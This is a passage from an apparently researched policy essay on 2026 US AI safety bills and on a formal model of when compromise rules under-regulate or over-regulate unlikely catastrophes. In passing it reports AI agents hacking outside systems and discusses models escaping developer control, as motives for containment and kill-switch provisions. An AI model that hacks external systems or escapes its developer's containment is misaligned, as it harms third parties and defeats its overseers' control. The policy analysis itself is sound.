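In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked to add language on containment, meaning measures to keep an AI system inside the environment its developer intended. He also wanted a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders describing the recent incidents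 as "warning shots" and urging them to take up AI legislation immediately. They added that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also proposed requiring powerful models to have a "kill switch" and allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed having the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Roll Call reported that no bill had enough support to move forward.

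The incident had less effect on the people who could schedule a vote or sign a law. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police". President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over the companies.

His administration had used some of that power in June, when it invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock sees this as a reason for Congress to act, since without a law the executive branch will keep improvising and companies will have little protection. But a president who can already force a model off the market has less to gain from signing a bill that limits how he does so.

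### Why did the Senate talks stall?

In the Senate, Cruz was by then negotiating a safety bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

US Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require AI developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators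 weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Negotiators were still debating how much power the government should have, and Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

These ideas were stricter than California's SB 53 and closer to SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed.

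Maria Cantwell of Washington, the most senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had given the negotiators feedback but wasn't part of the talks. She argued that a meaningful law would require the most powerful models to be tested at the national laboratories, and she opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Her public criticism had unsettled the talks within a day of the optimistic reports, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

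Part of her objection is that the proposal Rozen described would allow the commerce secretary to demand proof and send auditors, but would not require him to do so. Bullock notes that the secretary at the time, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Suppose the state laws have a stringency of 0.3, and the federal law would have a stringency of 0.6 if the secretary used his powers and zero if he did not. If there is a 40% chance that he uses them, the federal law has an average stringency of 0.24, less than that of the state laws it would replace. It would be more stringent on average only if the chance were above 50%. Mandatory testing at the national laboratories would remove much of that uncertainty.

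Trump's opposition made a midpoint even harder to reach. If he would like no AI rules at all, he should prefer any preempting federal law below 0.3 to leaving the state laws in place. Cantwell should prefer only a law above 0.3. No level of stringency would suit both of them better than the state laws, so Congress would have to offer Trump something else he valued, such as uniform rules, or find the votes to override him.

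Congress was also short of time, as the House planned to sit for only one week before the midterm elections on 3 November and the Senate for about three. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

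### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The limit on other agencies would presumably have prevented the kind of order that took Fable 5 off the market in June, so Anthropic had a business reason to want it.

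Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Shakeel Hashim objected in the publication Transformer that auditors could certify themselves and that dangerous models would be much harder to block. Bullock repeated his warning that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 and was now at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

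Within days Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the bill. It conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough". This concession did not address the complaints about auditors or about blocking models.

A month later, Amodei's essay on pacing AI development went much further on government power. He asked Congress to let the government block risky training before it produced a dangerous model, and he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Criticism of the October draft may have influenced him, but he had already called for a slowdown in September. An essay also commits a company to less than a draft bill does, because nobody has to settle the exact wording.

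Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. The advocates who attacked the October draft also thought Anthropic was writing rules to suit itself, although they wanted stricter rules and Sacks wanted fewer. Sacks has a point that established companies can afford compliance more easily than new rivals can. But a rule can help Anthropic and still reduce the risk, and limits on training would restrict Anthropic's work too.

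The developers' position is therefore hard to place. On stopping a dangerous model, the FRONTIER Act is well on the advocates' side if Anthropic's October draft represents the developers, but it scores below 0 if Amodei's November plan does, because the bill provides for halting a model's deployment and Amodei also wants to block training. Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves is further from Amodei's position than the FRONTIER Act is. In the congressional debate, some politicians and investors are now at least as close to the low end of the scale as the companies that train the models.

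### What moved the texts?

Averaging explains very little about Congress's compromises on AI. The only clear case is the five-year pause, which failed. Its length split the difference between numbers of years, without reference to expert estimates of risk. No published account shows members of Congress combining estimates like Ruiz's and Holm's to choose a provision in any of the later texts.

Trades over preemption explain the House texts best. The June draft existed because one sponsor would accept oversight and the other would accept preemption. The main change in July altered the terms of that trade by preempting fewer laws. Senate negotiators were attempting a similar trade, which is why Cantwell's complaint that the federal side was too weak was so damaging.

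Incidents brought people into the negotiations and led to new requests. Trahan joined Obernolte because of what Mythos could do, and the Hugging Face break-in led to the request for containment language. Reports of agents hacking outside systems and warnings by departing AI researchers also made the Senate talks more urgent. But several things happened at once that summer, including Anthropic's dispute with the government and the companies' own calls for a slowdown, so the effect of any one incident is uncertain.

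Congress also provides a rough version of the earlier test for telling averaging from veto bargaining. After July, many members demanded stricter rules, but the president's stated limit did not change and no bill advanced. This fits veto bargaining better than averaging, but the test is weak because Congress had only a few working weeks and House leaders were opposed anyway.

The positions themselves changed the most. In June 2025, Cruz was trying to bar states from regulating AI for years, with no federal rules to replace theirs. By September 2026, he was negotiating a duty of care and a government power to block models. A midpoint between Cruz and Cantwell would have been considerably stricter by then, even if Cantwell's views had not changed.

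### Where do the bills stand?

| Proposal | Last known step |
|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Senate removed it in 2025, by 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Referred to two House committees, 23 July 2026 |
| Bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks stalled before introduction, late September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Company promised a revision, October 2026 |
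| Amodei's plan | Essay, November 2026 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Bills expire if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them.

Members of the new Congress seem more willing to regulate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says they have shown an appetite for "heavy-handed" rules. Londono expects the threat of a veto to push them towards lighter rules and considers that an opportunity. The threat will have that effect only if Trump would sign a light bill, and in September he suggested that he wanted no new rules. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate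 if every member voted.

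## When does a midpoint regulate an unlikely catastrophe too little or too much?

A rule halfway between two sides' demands can be the best one available, much too weak for the danger, or worse than no rule at all. The result depends largely on how much damage a catastrophe would do compared with the cost of preventing it, as a small model shows.

Let s be a rule's stringency, from 0 to 1. Complying with the rule costs c × s² ÷ 2, so a half-strict rule costs a quarter as much as the strictest. This assumes that companies take the cheapest precautions first. Without a rule, a catastrophe that does damage D has probability p. Every extra unit of stringency removes the same amount of expected damage, and the strictest rule removes all of it. A legislator wants to make this total as small as possible:

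expected loss = c × s² ÷ 2 + p × D × (1 − s)

Tightening the rule slightly adds cost at a rate of c × s and prevents damage at a rate of p × D. She should keep tightening until the two rates are equal or she reaches the strictest rule:

best s = p × D ÷ c, up to a maximum of 1

She can take p from the estimates of the two groups who debated AI risk in 2023. Hadshar reports these as 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants, which gives a mean of 10.06%. The ratio D ÷ c measures the stakes. When it is 5, the damage from a catastrophe would be ten times the cost of the strictest rule.

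### When is the midpoint about right?

At stakes of 5, the sceptics want a stringency of 0.006, which is almost no rule, and the concerned group wants 1. The midpoint is 0.503. A legislator who trusts both groups equally gets the same result by multiplying the average of their probability estimates, 10.06%, by 5.

The best rule is proportional to the probability, so she gets the same answer whether she averages the beliefs or the demands. This holds at any stakes below 5. In the invented testing case, where testing halved the risk at a steady rate, the midpoint matched the geometric mean instead.

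The midpoint also suits a legislator who refuses to say how far she trusts each group. With c set to 1, a rule of 0.503 does about 0.12 worse than the best rule, whether the sceptics or the concerned group is right. Any other rule would do worse in one of the two cases. The judges who limited California's prison population could have defended their midpoint the same way.

### When is it too weak?

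Now suppose the catastrophe would be ten times worse, so the stakes are 50. The sceptics want 0.06. The formula gives the concerned group 10, but the strictest possible rule is 1, so they still ask for 1. The midpoint rises only to 0.53, while the best rule at the mean probability is now 1. With c still at 1, the expected loss is 2.50 at the midpoint and 0.50 under the strictest rule.

The midpoint hardly moved because the concerned group was already asking for the maximum when the stakes were 5. Their demand can't rise any further as the danger grows, so a legislator who looks only at demands won't notice the increase in danger.

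Refusing to choose between the groups doesn't justify the midpoint here. A rule of 0.53 leads to a loss 4.34 greater than the best rule would if the concerned group is right, but only 0.11 greater if the sceptics are right. A legislator who wanted to limit her worst possible mistake would choose about 0.96.

High stakes seem realistic for some rules. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and the end of civilization would presumably cost at least that much. If the strictest testing rule cost $500 billion, the stakes would be at least 100. They could be as low as 5 only if the strictest rule cost $10 trillion or more. A permanent ban on superintelligence could conceivably cost that much, but 180 days of testing could not.

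However, the strictest rule might not remove all the danger. If it removes only a tenth, the best rule for stakes of 50 is the same as the best rule for stakes of 5 when the strictest rule removes all of it. Advocates of strict rules therefore have to show both that a catastrophe would be terrible and that the rules would work.

### When is it too strict?

At stakes of 5, a legislator who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should use a probability of about 2.1%, which makes the best rule 0.11. If she instead pools the two estimates with the geometric mean of odds, she gets 1.7% and a best rule of 0.09. The midpoint of the demands is 0.503 in both cases, because it does not depend on whom she believes.

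For the legislator who trusts the sceptics nine to one, the expected loss is 0.18 at the midpoint, 0.105 with no rule and 0.100 with the best rule, so she would do better to vote against the compromise. In this model, a rule more than twice as strict as the best one is always worse than no rule, unless the best rule is close to the maximum.

| Stakes (D ÷ c) | Midpoint of demands | Best if she trusts both equally | Best if she trusts sceptics nine to one | Best at a pooled 1.7% |
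|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

At stakes of 50, the midpoint is too weak for a legislator with any of these beliefs. At stakes of 20, it is too weak for one legislator and somewhat too strict for the others. The choice of pooling formula therefore matters most when the stakes are low or moderate.

Exaggerated demands can also make the midpoint too strict. At stakes of 1, the concerned group should want only 0.2, and the best rule at the mean probability is 0.10. If the concerned group asks for 1 as a bargaining tactic and the sceptics ask for nothing, the midpoint is 0.5.

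### Protection that starts at a threshold

So far we have assumed that half a precaution removes half the danger, but some precautions do nothing until they are strong enough. For example, if a foreign intelligence service wants to steal a model, money spent on security that stops only amateur hackers is wasted.

Suppose a rule gives no protection below a stringency of 0.8 and complete protection at 0.8 or above. The table uses the mean probability of 10.06%, with c = 1 and D = 5.

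| Rule | Cost of complying | Expected damage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The midpoint is the worst of the three because companies pay for precautions that prevent nothing. If the concerned group knew about the threshold and asked for only 0.8, the midpoint would fall to 0.4 and the loss to 0.58, which is still worse than no rule.

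One of the two sides is therefore right about the policy. A rule of 0.8 is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 6.4%. At the pooled estimate of 1.7%, the legislator should not adopt a rule.

In practice, nobody knows where such a threshold lies. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, discusses the same problem with pollution, which may do little harm until it passes an unknown tipping point. He thinks this uncertainty favours earlier and stronger intervention, but he gives no formula for how much stronger.

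The effect depends on what the legislator knows about the threshold. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a rule of 0.5 has an even chance of being strong enough. Its expected damage is the same as in the original model, so the midpoint can be right again. If she knows only that the threshold is between 0.6 and 1, she needs the strictest rule to be sure it will work. That rule costs 0.50, almost exactly the expected loss from doing nothing, so regulating has almost no net benefit.

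### Fat tails

The model treats D as a single number, although the worst disasters could be far worse than the typical one. Climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5%. According to *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018), such outcomes account for around half or more of the expected loss from climate change.

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected loss from some dangers may have no reliable value. Very large disasters are so rare that nobody has enough data to learn how quickly their probability falls as their size grows. An analyst therefore has to allow for the possibility that it falls slowly, which produces a fat tail, where probability falls more slowly than exponentially as disasters get larger. An extra unit of consumption is also worth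 more to poorer people, and in Weitzman's model its value rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. This rise outweighs the falling probability, so the expected value of having a little more to consume after the disaster grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

Societies don't pay infinite amounts for anything, so Weitzman put a floor under consumption to get a finite answer. He set its level by how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization ending, and the answer depends heavily on that amount. In his example, if people value avoiding the end of civilization at 1,000 times a year's consumption, they would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of it. If the multiple is 100, they would give up 33%. For the sceptics' 0.12% chance, the same formula gives 55% with a multiple of 1,000 and 11% with a multiple of 100.

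In the stringency model, even the sceptics should want the strictest rule once the stakes pass about 833, so both sides would want the same rule. Most sceptics don't want the strictest rule, so they presumably put a lower value on the damage, expect the rule to achieve less, or reject this way of reasoning.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, rejected part of it in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), objecting that the theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad, which implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of impact.

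He also tested whether the distribution of real disasters has tails fat enough for the theorem to hold. Using changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated how quickly large declines become rarer. With those tails, the theorem would hold only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed. This is weaker evidence for AI than for ordinary economic shocks, because no country's depression resembles human extinction. Weitzman's original complaint also applies, that past data can't be used to estimate the probability of something far outside past experience.

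Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem contains no policy. If an asteroid were going to destroy the world and nobody could deflect it, the scale of the destruction would not justify spending money on deflection. Similarly, an enormous D justifies a strict AI rule only if the rule makes the catastrophe less likely. If a strict rule could itself lead to a disaster, for instance by letting a reckless rival take the lead, then strict and lax rules both have fat tails, and the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

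Both economists mentioned catastrophes caused by machines but didn't analyse them. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable catastrophes, though his intuition was that climate change was worse. Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events worth watching. He also suggested a useful check, which is to see whether the best policy keeps changing as more and more unlikely disasters are included. If the rule can't exceed 1, the best policy eventually stops changing.

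### Irreversible harm and learning

The legislator also has to decide when to act. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings $10 billion of benefits if it is safe and does $80 billion of damage if it isn't. On average, release is worth $9 billion minus $8 billion, or $1 billion, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test.

But if a year of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefits by a tenth, she can wait and allow the release only if it is safe. That option is worth 90% of $9 billion, or $8.1 billion. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A wilderness that is preserved now can still be built on later, but building on it permanently removes the option to preserve it.

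The answer changes if the developer can undo the release. If it could withdraw a dangerous model after only $5 billion of damage, releasing now would be worth $8.5 billion, more than waiting. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published.

Irreversible costs can favour waiting before passing a rule. Pindyck points out that environmental policies commit money that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait, while irreversible damage is a reason to act early. Suppose a law would make developers build a $400 million testing centre, which would prevent $5 billion of damage if models prove dangerous. If the chance of that is again 10%, the centre's expected benefit is $500 million, so building it now is better than never building it. But if conclusive evidence will arrive in a year and only a fifth of the damage would happen before then,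 waiting has an expected cost of $140 million, including the chance of having to build the centre later. That is much less than the $400 million cost of building now. If four fifths of the damage would happen in that first year, waiting would cost $440 million, and building now would be better.

Halving a rule is often a poor response to either problem. Letting a developer send a model's weights to half its customers risks much the same irreversible harm as letting it send them to everyone, and half a testing centre may be useless.

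A gradual release can work better. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that might cause a disaster after it has spread through the economy, when some industries can no longer give it up. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. For example, if a coming disaster had about a 10% chance of arriving each year, the concerned group's estimate should fall from 20% to about 8% after ten years without one. The best plan is to start where the harm would be smallest, expand slowly, and speed up only once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

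They also find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that promises faster growth should usually be adopted more slowly. Its capacity for harm grows along with its benefits, and a short delay matters less to the total benefit over many years.

In their model, people learn about the danger simply because time passes. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the conclusion can reverse if people learn mostly by using AI. Faster adoption then exposes problems sooner, and is easier to justify when society can undo it. Each argument seems right for different dangers. Wide use is a good way to discover that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but a terrible way to find out whether a model can help someone design a pandemic virus.

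*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company doesn't bear all the harm it causes, or gains more than society does when things go well, and that nobody can reverse the spread of the technology. The regulator works out how far she would let the technology spread by each date if she controlled it herself, and makes that the legal maximum. A company that knows more than she does may still go slower. She revises the maximum as evidence arrives. Of the schemes they consider, this one gives the best guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants.

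Such a speed limit may well lie between a ban and no rule, so it can look like a compromise. But it should change only in response to new evidence, not to either side's demands.

### Bank capital before 2008

Bank rules before the financial crisis are probably the best example of too little protection against an unlikely disaster. A bank's capital is the part of its assets that belongs to its shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The international agreement Basel I required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. When the crisis came, governments had to put public money into banks to keep them from failing.

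*Capital Buffers* (Dagher, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much capital would have absorbed the losses in past banking crises, using data on bad loans from 105 of them. In advanced economies, 15% to 23% would have been enough in most cases. Raising capital to that level would have prevented many crises, but raising it further would have prevented few more, because larger losses are rare.

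Miles, Marcheggiano and Yang also found that the desirable amount of capital was much larger than banks had been using, and above the stricter targets of Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis. *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area* gives a main estimate of about 22%, with a range of 15% to 30% under other assumptions, though the best ratio for Belgium was 8%. According to VoxEU's *How much capital should banks have*, some major global banks held capital equal to 3% of their total assets before the crisis, compared with 8% to 12% for American and British banks in the early 20th century.

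Banks reply that capital is expensive and that higher requirements make loans cost more. An economist at the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, has argued that requirements are now too high, if anything. Money and Banking's *Setting Bank Capital Requirements* (2020) objects that he relies partly on a 2010 study whose assumptions led to a low answer. Dagher and colleagues add that banks usually hold more than the minimum and that shareholders with more to lose take fewer risks. They therefore think the right legal requirement is below their range of 15% to 23%. The old minimum was probably still too low, but by less than that range suggests.

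The evidence here doesn't show that negotiators chose 8% as a midpoint. They did split the difference on a later rule, which limited how far banks could use their own risk models to reduce their required capital. The United States wanted a floor of 75% of what the standard method would require, France wanted 70%, and negotiators agreed on 72.5%, according to an opinion article in Shine. A midpoint between those two positions couldn't satisfy someone like the economist Anat Admati, who wanted capital well above 20% and whose position wasn't one of the two.

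### US nuclear licensing

Critics of American nuclear regulation make the opposite complaint, that it is too strict. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, causing no detectable harm to public health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then demanded safety changes, including at plants already under construction. The commission approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and coal plants, whose smoke kills people even in normal operation, supplied much of the country's electricity.

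A hypothetical example shows how safety rules could cause deaths in this way. Suppose five more years of review reduce the chance of a nuclear reactor accident that would kill 10,000 people by one in 10,000. The review saves one life on average. If a coal plant runs in the reactor's place during those years and its pollution kills 20 people a year, the review also causes 100 deaths. A regulator responsible only for nuclear accidents would count the life saved but not the deaths from pollution.

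Licensing doesn't explain everything, however. Utilities were cancelling reactors before the accident, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. The two reactors that the commission approved in Georgia in 2012 ran years late and cost more than $30 billion, largely because of problems with design and construction. Defenders of the strictest rules can also point out that American reactors have never had an accident like Chernobyl, although nobody can tell how much those rules contributed to that record.

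Congress evidently accepted part of the criticism, because in 2024 it told the commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The case is still weaker than the one about banks, because it depends on how many reactors companies would have built under milder rules. It also doesn't directly test a midpoint, since critics think the commission gave too much weight to one danger, not that it split the difference.

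### Which AI provisions fit which variant?

| Provision | Closest variant | Likely effect of a midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Threshold for each company | May deter nobody |
| Reporting deadlines | Gradual protection | Often reasonable, but too slow for some incidents |
| Audits | Threshold, with costs that nobody can recover | A later start may make sense, a powerless auditor doesn't |
| Release bans | High stakes and irreversible harm | A temporary hold may work, a narrow ban may not |

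A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the expected fine is smaller than the saving. Suppose ignoring a duty saves it $20 million and the state catches half of all violations. To deter it, the fine must exceed $40 million, so New York's final $1 million, the legislature's $10 million and the $5.5 million midpoint are all too small. Across many companies with different savings, each increase in the fine deters a few more. Companies also care about their reputations, which may make small fines more effective than this suggests.

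Reporting deadlines fit the first version of the model better. If officials use the reports to look for patterns over months, nine days is nearly as good as three. But if thieves can copy and misuse an AI model within hours, even three days may be too long, and a separate duty to warn of imminent danger matters more.

An audit reduces risk only if the auditor can recognize a dangerous model and someone is required to act on the finding. Illinois's audits mainly test companies against their own plans, so they could fail to meet these conditions however often they take place. A later start can make sense because the money spent training auditors can't be recovered, but Illinois's one-year delay is a good compromise only if most of the danger comes after that year.

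The case for strictness is strongest for a ban on releasing models whose weights could not be taken back. A weaker ban that covers only imminent dangers might miss models that need more testing. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is easier to defend as a middle course because companies can resume their work afterwards. Regulators may also learn something in the meantime, but if they don't, the wait only postpones the decision.

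### What the model leaves out

The model includes the cost of complying with a rule, but it has no separate term for benefits that arrive late. Suppose AI would prevent 100,000 deaths a year through better medicine, so that a year's delay would mean 100,000 more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the delay must reduce its probability by 0.00125 percentage points to save as many lives on average. That is about 1% of the sceptics' estimate of the risk and one part in 16,000 of the concerned group's estimate. Even a sceptic could therefore support a year's delay if it made AI noticeably safer, but not if companies did nothing to reduce the risk in that time.

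Developers in other countries may not follow the rule. If 40% of the danger comes from them, the best level of strictness falls from 0.50 to 0.30, assuming stakes of 5 and the mean probability. It falls further if strict rules drive work abroad, but could rise if other governments copy those rules.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a government that wants to limit both the danger from AI and the delay to its development. In his main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without safety research. Doing enough research to meet the limit would take about 17 months, even with all of a company's computing power. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government allows 12 months of delay so that a rival can't catch up, which gives the company 30 months. The government can therefore meet both limits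 only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

Splitting the difference over the delay would leave much less room for error. If legislators allowed 6 months instead of 12, the company would have 24 months in total, and safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed. If it were only 60% as productive, the compromise would violate the safety limit, while the 12-month delay might have met it.

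In Gan's scenario, doing safety research first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if the research is close to the minimum productivity the plan needs, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which is firmly on the concerned side, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

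Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of running existing ones. A pause stops only the first danger, and the second continues every month. In the stringency model, a stricter rule always reduces the danger, but a long pause with little safety research could increase it.

The model also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. A developer's shareholders may pay for a rule that mostly protects people in other countries, or patients may wait longer for a treatment so that everyone faces a smaller risk. Two legislators could therefore agree on every number in the model and still vote differently.
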